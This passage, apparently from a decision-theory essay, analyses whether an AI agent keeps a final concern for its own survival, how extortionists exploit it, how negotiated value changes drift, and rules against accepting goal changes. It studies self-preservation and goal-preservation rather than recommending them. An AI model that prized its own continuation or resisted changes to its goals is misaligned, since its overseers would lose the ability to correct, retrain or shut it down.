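Once the agent has the floor, it has no reason to remove it in this situation. A successor without the floor would give in and get 5. If the agent keeps the floor, it gets 10 if the extortionist stays away and expects 8, by its new utilities, if the extortionist doesn't. A floor can therefore be more stable than a surrogate goal, because removing the floor attracts threats instead of deflecting them.

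A ranking that puts destruction last by giving it a large penalty may be less stable. An extortionist could threaten to destroy the agent unless it gives up its special concern for survival. Suppose refusing carries a 50% chance of destruction, while complying carries a 3% chance because the changed agent would be less careful. An agent that puts survival first will comply, and a larger penalty gives it a stronger reason to do so.

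A series of changes can also leave an agent with values it would never have agreed to adopt directly. Suppose one agent wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, they both decide to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they expect cooperation to produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the lost paperclips. The first agent now wants to eliminate paperclips, which it originally wanted most, although it approved of each change at the time.

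The agent could have protected itself at the first step by adding a rule against ever accepting a change that conflicted with its original goals. But such a rule may make it a less attractive ally, because its partner has to worry about what the rule will block later.

### Destruction can happen without anyone naming it

Yudkowsky's argument about deletion works for the piece of paper because nobody would make such a paper unless it appeared in the AI's utility function. But fires, floods and hardware failures can destroy an agent whatever its utility function contains. If the agent removed its special concern about destruction, its successor would take fewer precautions against these threats, and the current agent would count that as a loss.

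Destruction therefore meets the first condition of Yudkowsky's repair, since it would happen anyway. But it doesn't meet the condition that the event be easy to prevent, because an agent that puts survival first can always take more precautions.

Whether the agent keeps its concern then depends on how much the concern lowers the risk from accidents and how much it raises the risk from threats. Suppose the agent's chance of accidental destruction this year is 1% with the concern and 3% without it, and extortionists would threaten to destroy it only if it had the concern. Keeping the concern makes the agent safer if the extortionists have less than a 2% chance of destroying it, and less safe if their chance is higher.

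These figures may also overstate the number of extra accidents. A successor that cared only about paperclips would still have an instrumental reason to maintain its hardware and avoid fires. The more precautions it would take for that reason, the less the agent loses by deleting its final concern for survival, and the smaller the threat that would make deletion worthwhile.

The agent might do better than deletion by keeping its concern about accidents and making itself strongly dislike giving in to threats, as long as extortionists could see the change. It would still protect itself from fires, but threatening it would be pointless. The agent would need a definition of a threat that it could apply, and the line between a threat and a hard bargain is not obvious. A supplier that refuses to repair the agent's failing hardware without payment is leaving the agent to be destroyed unless it hands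 over resources, and an agent that refused every such demand would not survive long.
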